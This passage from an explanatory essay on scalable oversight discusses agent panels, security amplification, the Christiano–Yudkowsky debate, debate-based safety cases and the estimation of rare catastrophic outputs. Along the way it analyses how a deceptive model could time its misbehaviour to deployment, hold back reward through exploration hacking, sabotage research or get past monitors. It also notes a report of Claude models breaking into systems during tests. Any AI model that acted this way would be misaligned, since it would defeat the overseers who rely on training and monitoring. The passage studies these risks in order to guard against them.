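If each agent has a 1% chance of being malicious, two or more of the three are malicious only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is malicious about 2.9% of the time, and the vote then helps only if the two honest agents can recognise a bad proposal. If they never can, the choice is random and the failure rate stays at 1%, but if they always can, it falls to 0.03%. In that best case, ten panels working together would fail about 0.3% of the time, so the developers would have a more capable and more reliable system than a single agent.

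The gain disappears quickly if the honest agents are less perceptive. Suppose the single bad proposal wins one time in thirty. Each panel then fails about 0.13% of the time, and ten panels together fail about 1.3% of the time, worse than the original 1%. Christiano would repeat the vote to lower the rate further, but judging one another leaves the agents less time for the task.

He also pointed out that voting on designs differs from running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer, because a calculation has one right answer but there may be many good designs for a plant. If an agent picks at random among 99 good designs and one bad one, and the agents with good designs can't agree, voting can't lower the failure rate below 1%. On a long project, three honest agents may begin with three different plans. Once the panel has chosen one, the other agents can't take over from its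 author unless they understand the plan well enough to continue it. The agents must also be about equally capable, since a brilliant malicious agent could outwit two ordinary honest ones.

The scheme's main assumption is that each agent is either good on every input or malicious, and that chance decides which. But some questions may mislead nearly every agent. If a question misleads each agent 60% of the time, a majority of three agents will be misled about 65% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

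### Splitting an attack into harmless pieces

Christiano proposed security amplification for those questions, to make harmful inputs harder to find. His *universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. An attack on the engineering assistant's overseer could be a long, brilliant argument that the usual safety limits don't apply to this plant.

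The idea is to keep any single helper from seeing enough of an input to be manipulated by it. Let *k*₀ be the complexity of the basic questions that nobody can break down further, and *k*ᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one helper. If *k*ᴬ is greater than *k*₀, a group can keep dividing a dangerous input until all the pieces are safe. For example, if complexity were just length, basic questions had 20 words, and a successful attack on a helper needed at least 200, a group that only ever passed around 20-word pieces could safely handle a 3,000-word project file.

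In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) records that $3,000 went to a commenter, Eric Langlois, for an argument against this kind of security. Langlois observed that a group useful enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation. An attacker could therefore send it an input that amounts to a program, and the group would run it without any member seeing anything alarming. Hackers already take over software in a similar way, by stringing together fragments of its own code. William Saunders added that showing each helper less may make it harder for the group to notice such an attack.

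Christiano later accepted that his particular method of splitting up inputs could not work by itself, though he still found the general approach plausible. Even if that approach worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human, and training the next model can introduce new ones.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that one bad answer could "infect" the rest of a tree of questions. FAR.AI still judged iterated amplification by imitation to be less risky than debate. A debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, so training encourages it to exploit any weakness in the judge, whereas a model that consults copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. FAR.AI called these risk ratings subjective and noted that such a model would also have unusually good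 information about its own weaknesses.

### Whether helpfulness survives in small pieces

The largest prize, $5,000, went to a post by Wei Dai and the discussion around it. Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, asked whether a system can learn corrigibility from pieces small enough to be safe. He took corrigibility to mean being helpful to users and keeping them in control.

He compared corrigibility to translation. A skilled translator knows far more about a language than she can explain, and much of that knowledge would be useless if she saw one word at a time instead of whole sentences in context. A person trying to be helpful also relies on knowledge they can't put into words when they form a picture of the user, work out what the request means, and weigh it against what else the user cares about.

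Suppose the owners tell the engineering assistant to "make the plant easy to approve". Anyone who has followed the conversation knows they want a safe design with clear documents. A helper that sees only those words could take them as a request to hide the hazards, and might not notice the other reading. Dai expected a system made of such helpers to be too literal and to lack independent judgment about what users need.

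The system might make up for this by learning from books, recordings and people outside it. But Dai saw little advantage in this over training an ordinary model on the same material. Asking outsiders large questions would also bring back the danger of corruption, and asking only small ones to avoid it would again lose most of what they know.

Christiano called this a reasonable objection to his best guess about how amplification could work, but not a decisive one. He used "corrigible" to describe a system that helps *to the best of its abilities*, however limited. A literal-minded helper can be corrigible in that sense, and he expected amplified systems to get better at understanding users and noticing ambiguity. He admitted that even this definition wasn't quite right and that he had no simple alternative. Dai added a note to his post saying that he had used the word differently.

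The reply answers the charge that working in small pieces makes a system disloyal, but a loyal overseer can still approve a lethal plant if it misunderstands what it reads. How much this matters depends on what the overseer has to judge. Small pieces may be enough to check whether the assistant has left notes for later projects, but deciding whether a whole design could cause large-scale harm seems much closer to translation.

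### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that a system made of good parts would itself be good. His argument in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) reverses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Searle concludes that the system can't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky holds that the system can understand Chinese even though the man does not, in which case the man's good intentions have no influence on what the system says in Chinese.

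Christiano described a large group of people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another, with nobody aware of the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". As a test, he imagined workers who can learn algebra in a day but no more, and asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. They might do it by following rules they don't understand. If so, they couldn't tell whether the group was using the technique for good or evil, even if they were free to break the rules.

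Christiano agreed that combining well-meaning agents doesn't guarantee a well-meaning system. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong result. His plan was to begin with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any harmful optimisation, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still collectively carry out a harmful search, which would put everyone "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide difficult thinking into parts, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

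Yudkowsky was also sceptical about the first step. He argued elsewhere that training a model to do X produces something that mostly does X, with "weird squiggles" where it does something else. These are hard to notice on familiar inputs, but a powerful system produces unusual inputs as it looks for unusual solutions. Ordinary training, which leaves these squiggles, would have to produce the first helper. That helper would already be dangerous, because it would have to be intelligent enough to build safe successors better than ordinary training can.

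He distrusted the chain itself for a similar reason. If people could check each small step of reasoning and be sure that the steps add up to a safe and intelligent system, they would already know enough to build one directly. He compared the plan to reforming a government by having voters elect representatives slightly wiser than themselves, who elect slightly wiser ones, and so on to the top. Adding levels won't keep representatives honest unless somebody knows how to keep them honest at one level.

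Christiano replied that he needed only a model that never fails catastrophically, not one that matches the training signal exactly. Such a model can keep well away from anything that looks irreversible. The developers would also keep training it on the strange inputs the system produces, so those inputs would become familiar. He guessed that large enough networks with enough data could learn to resist inputs designed to fool them.

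He partly agreed about the chain of overseers. He thought that any safe way to amplify a model could probably also produce a safe AI without the repeated training, but would take an enormous amount of computation. He took this as a sign that the problem was hard. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its designers needed a method that would play perfectly with unlimited computation, and training made that method practical with limited computation.

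Yudkowsky's argument about composition refutes the assumption that combining safe parts automatically produces a safe system. Christiano supplies the missing premise, that nothing in the combined system optimises for a harmful result, but someone has to check that it holds. For this he intended to rely on informed oversight and on methods for finding situations where an agent fails. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

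Experience with Go favours Yudkowsky on the squiggles. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version by exploiting weaknesses. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be especially hard to exploit, because they are trained specifically to beat an adversary. The result shows that a program with superhuman average performance can still have large weaknesses, and a judge that usually gives excellent verdicts may have them too. It doesn't refute Christiano, whose argument relied on repeated training against such attacks.

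### Errors that the overseers share

The attack on KataGo also worked against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two Go programs built by other teams. A panel of all three might therefore have lost to the same opponent, even though each program could have caught many of the others' ordinary mistakes.

If the individual failure rates stay the same, shared flaws lower the risk that a chain fails but raise the risk that a panel does. In the 20-step chain, a 1% risk at each step gives an 18% overall risk if the failures are independent, but only a 1% risk if one common flaw causes all of them. For a panel, suppose that three agents each fail 1% of the time and that a tenth of those failures come from a flaw they all have. The chance that at least two fail together rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, and most of that comes from the shared flaw.

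Hubinger considers a stricter panel that acts only when every model in it agrees, so one acceptable model is enough to block an unacceptable action. If five models each had an independent 20% chance of being bad, the chance that all five were bad would be about 1 in 3,000. If the same training process gave them all the same fault, the chance would still be 20%. Hubinger therefore regards such panels as a way to strengthen an existing safety argument.

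Panels also add a lot of computational overhead. Christiano once described a scheme with a million different predictors, at least one of which would happen to be honest. When Yudkowsky objected to the overhead, Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and wrote that even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed", because less careful developers would get ahead.

Engels and others study chains of overseers in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Goel and others argue that shared errors undermine oversight in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

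Shared errors matter more as AI systems take over checking their successors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce a badly misleading safety case even if none of them is trying to sabotage it. Such research aims for an overall estimate of the probability that the next generation of agents isn't scheming. If those agents will do alignment research themselves, the estimate must also cover the quality of their research. The argument is theoretical, but it doesn't assume that the danger comes from a corrupt helper, as much of the debate about recursion does.

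Suppose the engineering assistant has learned from a widely used textbook that two by-products are harmless together, and the textbook is wrong. The AI that checks the assistant learned from the same textbook, and so did the AI that checks that overseer. All three are honest, yet they approve the plant. A fourth model trained on the same textbook wouldn't help, but a chemist could find the mistake in an afternoon by mixing a few drops of each by-product.

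## Whether a worst-case guarantee can rest on a judge trusted only on average

One wrong sentence in a textbook about combining two by-products would barely lower an overseer's accuracy across thousands of test questions. The error becomes deadly only if an engineering assistant designs a plant where those by-products meet. Researchers can measure a judge's average accuracy, but a worst-case guarantee depends on how the judge evaluates the worst outputs of one particular model.

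### Flagged outputs and missed catastrophes

The judge either flags a catastrophic output or passes it. Therefore

*P*(catastrophe) ≤ *P*(flag) + *P*(catastrophe and no flag).

The right-hand side can be larger than the left because the flag rate, *P*(flag), includes false alarms. Developers can lower the flag rate by penalising the model for every flag, but they can't penalise it for a catastrophe that the judge missed. Missed catastrophes may still become rarer if the model learns to avoid catastrophes in general, but developers can't tell from the verdicts whether this has happened.

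Suppose the engineering assistant makes one unacceptable proposal per million, or about ten in ten million. A judge that reviews every proposal and misses 1% of the unacceptable ones at random passes 0.1 of those ten on average, or one for every hundred million proposals. Suppose instead that the judge catches every kind of unacceptable proposal except one, in which two harmless products form a poison when mixed. If all of the assistant's unacceptable proposals are of that kind, the judge passes all ten.

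Both judges would score 99% on a test in which mixing poisons made up 1% of the unacceptable proposals, so the developers can't tell from the score whether to expect 0.1 missed catastrophes or ten. They would need to know whether the judge's errors are related to the model's, and a test on other people's examples doesn't measure that.

### What a clean record proves

Hubinger's formula for the risk after a clean training record, *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1), takes only a few lines to derive. Let *p* be the unknown probability that the model behaves acceptably at any one step, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The chance of *n* acceptable steps in a row is *p*^*n*, so after such a record the probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)*p*^*n*. The chance that the next *m* steps are all acceptable is then

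∫₀¹ *p*^*m* · (*n* + 1)*p*^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After nine clean steps, for instance, the chance of a failure in the next ten is 50%.

The derivation assumes that the developers know each step was acceptable, but they know only that the judge passed it. If the judge catches only one failure in ten, at random, a million clean verdicts provide about as much evidence as 100,000 steps known to be clean. The risk over the next 10,000 steps then rises from about 1% to about 9%. If the judge never catches the kind of failure this model has, clean verdicts provide no evidence about that kind of failure, however many there are.

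The derivation also uses the same *p* for training and deployment. A model that can tell the two apart may have a *p* of 1 in training and a much lower *p* in deployment. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* concludes that the calculation requires the two settings to have no detectable difference, which is very hard to arrange.

Even that wouldn't stop a deceptive model from misbehaving at random, with some chance that it first does so after training. Suppose it behaves well at each step with probability *p*, and gains only if it gets through all *n* training steps and then misbehaves at least once in *m* deployment steps. Its chance of success is *p*^*n*(1 − *p*^*m*), which is greatest when *p*^*m* = *n*/(*n* + *m*). With that choice of *p*, a model that gets through training misbehaves during deployment with probability *m*/(*n* + *m*), almost exactly the figure from the uniform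 prior. When training and deployment are equally long, the model gets through training half the time and then misbehaves half the time. The uniform prior, which looked pessimistic for honest accidents, is therefore about right for this kind of model.

A deceptive model could do more damage than these figures suggest by misbehaving only on the inputs that matter most. Hubinger considers using a model only in situations that it would expect to meet in training. The model might then be unable to tell deployment from training, but the developers would need access to its beliefs about both, and they would get only an average-case guarantee.

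### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how far training could reduce failures that only people can recognise. As a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, they had a language model continue short pieces of fiction, and people labelled a continuation as a failure if it described someone getting injured.

The researchers trained a classifier on those labels and used it to discard any continuation that seemed at all likely to contain an injury. Contractors, some of them using a software tool, then looked for passages that described an injury but got past the classifier. The researchers added these passages to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the search.

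On ordinary inputs, the filter reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, even before adversarial training. That was close to the lowest measurable rate, because people have to read a great many harmless stories to find one injury. Adversarial training didn't measurably change this rate, but it roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it.

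A rate of 0.003% would still mean about 300 injuries in ten million continuations, and 44 minutes is little obstacle to a determined attacker. AXRP's interview with Ziegler treats alignment as a combination of scalable oversight and catastrophe minimisation. The first roughly corresponds to missed catastrophes and the second to the flag rate, which is what Redwood worked on. Its judges could see an injury by reading a few sentences, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the model has information that the judge lacks.

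### Keeping every decision small

One response is to use the model only where rare failures don't matter. In 2021 Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. This requires both that no single action be catastrophic and that the AI be unable to seize resources or corrupt its own training before the developers can collect new data and retrain it.

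Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining catches up, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is that the AI's results fall short of an aligned system's by no more than a constant times

ρ*k*√*T*.

Suppose the engineering assistant only chooses standard parts, a wrong part costs at most $1,000 to replace, and retraining lags by 100 decisions. If the constant is 1, the total loss over a million decisions is at most $100 million, or $100 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the loss is at most $10 per decision. The average loss keeps falling because the assistant adapts to each new kind of project after a few cheap mistakes. The developers don't have to anticipate a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048, because if one appears, the assistant misbehaves only briefly before they retrain it.

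The mathematics behind this bound applies to simpler models than neural networks. Christiano expected something similar to hold for networks, based on experiments, not proof. The bound also assumes that the training signal is right. If the judge's training signal leaves the model wrong on a fraction ε′ of decisions, the loss can increase by up to ρε′*T*, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If ε′ is 1%, then after 100 million decisions the parts-choosing assistant's loss from the judge's errors equals its loss from the delay in retraining, and exceeds it from then on.

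The low-stakes setting makes rare errors tolerable but doesn't address systematic ones. Christiano warned that even if safeguards made any large change take thousands of days, AI systems could still ruin things through a thousand small steps, none of which people understood.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

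The agent works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps twelve hours, take out a document that resembles a research paper, and then reset the data centre. The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in a debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
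3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The claim about good play could fail if the agent avoids some high-reward strategies, so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might know a strong objection to its opponent's argument and never raise it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. To rule this out, Buhl and colleagues require an exploration guarantee, evidence that the agent isn't giving up substantial reward. One idea is to freeze one debater and train the other against it for longer. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

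"Scheming" and "deception" are hard to define, but an exploration guarantee only requires developers to ask whether the agent could have earned more reward, which is a much clearer question. Knowing this is useful only if the agent is rewarded for correct answers.

The claim about wrong answers relies on the theory of prover-estimator debate and on human judges. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random mistakes to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. They suggest checking people's judgments against known answers in subjects like mathematics, but acknowledge that a judge who does well there may do worse on questions without known answers. A judge that never notices mixing poisons could also pass this check.

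To keep the error rate low in use, the developers would have every action debated and would retrain the agent regularly. Some errors would remain, and Buhl and colleagues assume that each does as much harm as possible and that the agent coordinates them. They argue that effective sabotage requires more bad actions than the agent can take in one run.

For this step, the safety case needs a reason to think that errors don't cluster, as well as an average error rate. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is less than one in a million. But if an agent takes 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, its error rate is also 1%, and sabotage succeeds in a third of runs. Retraining between actions won't break up such a cluster if the judge approves each bad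 action in it.

As a further safeguard, the finished paper has to pass several separate debates. If the debates err independently, a false paper with a 10% chance of passing one would pass five once in 100,000 times. But a paper that exploits an error all the judges share would pass all five. Buhl and colleagues also list ways each run's isolation could fail, such as an agent interfering with the reset. Isolation needs to be checked in practice as well. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

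### From low stakes to high stakes

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines, even for low stakes. In a high-stakes setting, the claim that a few errors are harmless is false by definition. The claim about a stable error rate fails too, because developers can't wait for a catastrophe and then retrain. Buhl and colleagues argue that the low-stakes argument would still be valuable, since an early and carefully confined system might do the alignment research that later systems need.

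They hope to extend it in two ways. The first is to train on candidate actions before anyone carries them out. A plan for a doomsday device does no harm while it is only a candidate, so the developers could correct the agent for proposing it, as they would in a low-stakes setting. Generating many candidates for each decision could reduce the losses further. Buhl and colleagues think this might restore the claim about a stable error rate, but would only partly restore the claim that the remaining errors are harmless, because a bad candidate that the judge approves would still be carried out.

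The second hope is that the tools for an exploration guarantee would also help researchers build training data. If researchers could bring out the situations in which a model behaves differently, they could make the data resemble deployment closely enough to leave little room for surprises. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that human errors may be less common where the consequences are severe, in which case the judge's mistakes would mostly fall on outputs that do little damage. That is plausible for obvious disasters like an explosion at a plant, but less so for harm that a capable system has carefully disguised. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in any of this.

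### A judge that catches one catastrophe in a thousand

ARC would accept a much weaker judge, provided that it has some chance of catching every catastrophe. If the judge flags any catastrophic output with probability at least *c*, then *P*(flag) is at least *c* times *P*(catastrophe), and so

*P*(catastrophe) ≤ *P*(flag)/*c*.

This bound covers missed catastrophes as well as flagged ones. With a *c* of one in a thousand, a flag rate below 10^−15 would keep the chance of catastrophe below 10^−12. The judge must still meet a worst-case requirement, since *c* has to hold for every kind of catastrophe, but this is far easier than never missing one. The bound is useless for the judge that can't detect poisons being mixed, because its *c* is zero.

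Testing could not confirm a flag rate as low as 10^−15, so ARC wants to estimate it from the model's internal structure, without having to find an input that leads to a flag. This might also expose a deceptively aligned model. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use, perhaps one time in a billion, and attempt something catastrophic. If the detector flags one in a thousand of these attempts, the flag rate is 10^−12. A harmless model's rate should be much lower, because it would have to design something catastrophic by accident. The estimate can be rough as long as it distinguishes the two rates.

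False alarms limit how low the bound can go. If a harmless assistant sets off the detector once in a billion proposals, the bound can't fall below 10^−9/10^−3, or one in a million, and the deceptive model's 10^−12 is too small to distinguish from the false alarms. The detector must therefore almost never flag a useful, harmless model. ARC has given the detector less attention than the estimation problem because it thinks the plan is more likely to fail at estimation.

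ARC applies the same reasoning to the diamond in the vault. A skilled thief, or the AI itself, might tamper with the cameras so well that a detector noticed only once in a trillion attempts. If developers could estimate and reduce that probability, they might train the AI to protect the cameras without having seen a sophisticated attack.

A good estimator of such a number has to account for correlations. If a detector flags an action only when 20 features are all strong at once, and each is strong on one input in a hundred, the flag rate is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, provided the features are independent. But if one hidden cause turns on all 20 together, the true rate is one in a hundred. ARC gives the example of a network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks whether the answers match. They always do, but a method that works through the network one layer at a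 time, without tracking where each value came from, would put the chance of a match at 50%.

The estimate also applies only to the range of inputs someone has specified. A deceptive model might know of an opportunity that nobody thought to include. ARC answers that the estimate must account for everything the model knows about its future inputs, a requirement as demanding as informed oversight.

### Estimating what no test has found

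Some researchers extrapolate from failures that testers can observe. Because a model's replies are sampled, it has some probability, however small, of giving a harmful reply to a particular query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the largest of these probabilities in a set of queries grows predictably as the set gets larger. They used this trend to forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for query sets up to a thousand times larger than those they had tested. But the forecast covers only behaviour that the judge recognises, and it assumes that the trend continues. A model that misbehaves only after a certain date, or once a certain number is published, could break the trend without warning.

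Others try to calculate the probability itself. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, studies how to estimate the flag rate when it is far smaller than one over the number of samples anyone can practically draw. Counting flagged samples then nearly always gives zero, whether the true rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20. To make the problem manageable, Wu and Hilton replaced catastrophe with the model producing a particular rare next token (a word or part of one), which any program can check.

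Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several methods on this task in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their models were transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and had one, two or four layers. The chosen tokens came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. The true frequencies came from running about 4.3 billion inputs through each model, though the rarest tokens would come up only about four times in that many inputs.

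Methods that searched for inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so they returned an estimate of zero. An older method works with the model's internal activations. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so a thousand observations yield a million combinations. This method avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

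Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, generates variations on them, and sets a stricter threshold. If one in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. This method's estimates were closer to the truth overall, but they varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. The older method did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A safety auditor has good reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate, because some unnecessary caution is less harmful than the deaths that could follow from underestimating the risk of a catastrophe.

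Parulekar and Liu also describe work on complete replies by Angell and others (2026), who make a copy of a model that misbehaves more often, sample from it, and weight the results to recover the original model's much lower rate. This is closer to the engineering assistant's case, because a judge could examine a whole reply, but it estimates the risk for one fixed query at a time.

ARC has shown that an estimator can beat sampling on simple networks with random weights, without running any inputs (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). The algorithm summarizes how the values in each layer are distributed, starting with their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how the next layer changes that summary. On networks with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with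 a typical error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would nearly always miss such a rare event entirely.

The advantage shrank as networks got deeper, and at eight hidden layers the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. A greater limitation is that networks in practical use are trained, not random. Training gives a network structure that the algorithm doesn't take into account, and its accuracy guarantees don't cover trained networks. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train small networks to imitate random networks, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

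To handle trained networks, ARC plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it appears. Waiting until training ends could make the structure too hard to find. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its behaviour, and a finished network might be just as hard to read. ARC's researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure to improve estimates. He expects good small examples to help greatly, and says continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

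## Whether verdicts agree from one judge and one day to the next

ARC's estimates treat the catastrophe detector as a fixed function, which gives the same proposal the same verdict every time. Real overseers are less consistent. Two engineers may disagree about a chemical plant, and one of them may approve a design on Friday that she rejected on Monday. The effect on training depends mostly on whether these inconsistencies are random or systematic.

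### Noise and moving targets

Developers can reduce random disagreement by collecting more verdicts on each proposal. In Christiano's adversarial game, the engineering assistant has to get through *N* rounds in a row without a flag. If *N* is 500 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless proposals at random, even a perfectly safe assistant would get through only about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). If the developers instead take the majority of five independent verdicts on each proposal, the rate of false flags falls to about one in 100,000, and the safe assistant gets through 99.5% of the time.

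More verdicts don't help when the judges hold different standards. One judge might reject every plant that stores chlorine on site, because a tank could leak, while another rejects every plant that has chlorine delivered daily, because a lorry could crash. Each judge is consistent, but any plant that uses chlorine fails with one of them, so training pushes the assistant first one way and then the other. Christiano's argument that the corrections must end assumes a single fixed oracle and a policy that the oracle never marks. With these two judges, there may be no such policy for any chlorine project. A single judge whose standard drifts over several months can cause the same problem.

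A difference in strictness is less of a problem. If one judge tolerates a 1% chance of a leak and another only 0.1%, a design that satisfies the stricter judge satisfies both, and the developers lose only some useful designs. The assistant could also avoid the chlorine dispute by declining the project, because a useless answer can still be acceptable. Declining doesn't work if a judge considers refusal itself harmful, as one might when a suicidal person asks a chatbot for help.

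*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measured how much verdicts varied between runs and between judges when an AI judge compared two closely matched chatbots. When the researchers repeated the test without changing anything, 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Switching to a different judge moved the score by up to four points, and rerunning the test would not remove that difference.

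### Why 96% agreement can be poor

Agreement figures are easy to misread when unacceptable outputs are rare. Imagine two graders who each reject 5% of 1,000 outputs and give the same verdict on 96% of them:

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| First grader rejects | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Each grader rejects only 30 of the 50 outputs that the other rejects, or 60%. Most of their agreement is about outputs that nearly anyone would accept. If they had rejected 5% at random, they would both have accepted 0.95 × 0.95 of the outputs and both rejected 0.05 × 0.05, which makes 90.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that:

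κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A grader who accepted everything without looking would agree with either of these two 95% of the time, but the kappa would be 0.

Some researchers prefer raw percentages when one class dominates, and *Intent Laundering* (2026) gives that reason for using them. Its three human experts agreed pairwise on 82% of safety labels, while an AI judge agreed with the experts' majority on 90%. Comparing those two figures favors the AI judge, because a majority's labels are more consistent than one person's. If pairs of experts agreed on 82% of the responses, the three were split on about 27%, and the average expert sided with the majority on about 91%. The AI judge therefore did roughly as well as one of the experts,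 although each expert's own label counted toward the majority.

Kappa can't show whether a disagreement is random, so the developers need to put the same question to the same grader twice. If she reverses her own verdicts about as often as she disagrees with a colleague, their disagreement is probably random.

### AI graders with the same text in front of them

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that force a chatbot to choose between two legitimate values. They gave three AI graders OpenAI's complete Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, and asked whether responses from OpenAI's models complied. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as violations or unclear cases, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68%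 to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two graders after correcting for chance, was 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from carelessness. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude failed it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. No grader was the strictest on every subject, so the developers couldn't resolve disagreements by following the strictest one. In some cases the rules conflicted, because granting a risky request broke a safety rule and refusing it broke the rule to "assume best intentions". The requests in the study were deliberately difficult, and graders would presumably agree more often about ordinary ones.

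In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models judge whether responses in ordinary conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a demanding standard, since five judges who each made random errors 10% of the time would be split on 41% of cases. But the models were split on more than 85% of conversations for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it is hard to know what that rule requires of a response such as a recipe.

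Both studies used models that are now old, but more recent work still finds considerable disagreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that the amount of disagreement varies across six safety criteria. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a person and an automated grader gave the same label to 72 of 105 responses (kappa 0.56). They agreed on 67 of the 74 responses that the person labeled as plain compliance, refusal or a request for clarification, but on only 5 of the other 31.

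### When someone rewrites the policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether rewording a written policy, without changing its meaning, changed AI judges' verdicts. The judges read records of what an AI agent had done and called each one safe or unsafe under the policy. Three people confirmed that each reworded version meant the same as the original. The researchers counted how many verdicts changed beyond the number that changed when they repeated the test without rewording the policy.

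For three of the four small judges, moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same test was repeated. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, showed no extra changes, although about 6% of its verdicts differed between identical runs. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its verdict changes were on clear cases, between wordings that meant the same thing. Since rewording changed its verdicts no more often than repetition did, that figure may mostly reflect noise.

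A real change of standard had a far larger effect. Replacing strict language with lenient language, such as "must not" with "should avoid", changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. This is reassuring because it shows that the judges respond to what the policy says. But it also means that an editor who softens a few phrases halfway through training can change the target for a third or more of disputed cases. Half of the test cases came from a pool in which human labels depend on how strict the standard is, so the effect on everyday material would be smaller.

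### Three psychiatrists and a rubric

People don't necessarily agree with one another more than AI graders do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to messages the researchers had made up about mental health problems. They used detailed five-point scales and had first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable reliability.

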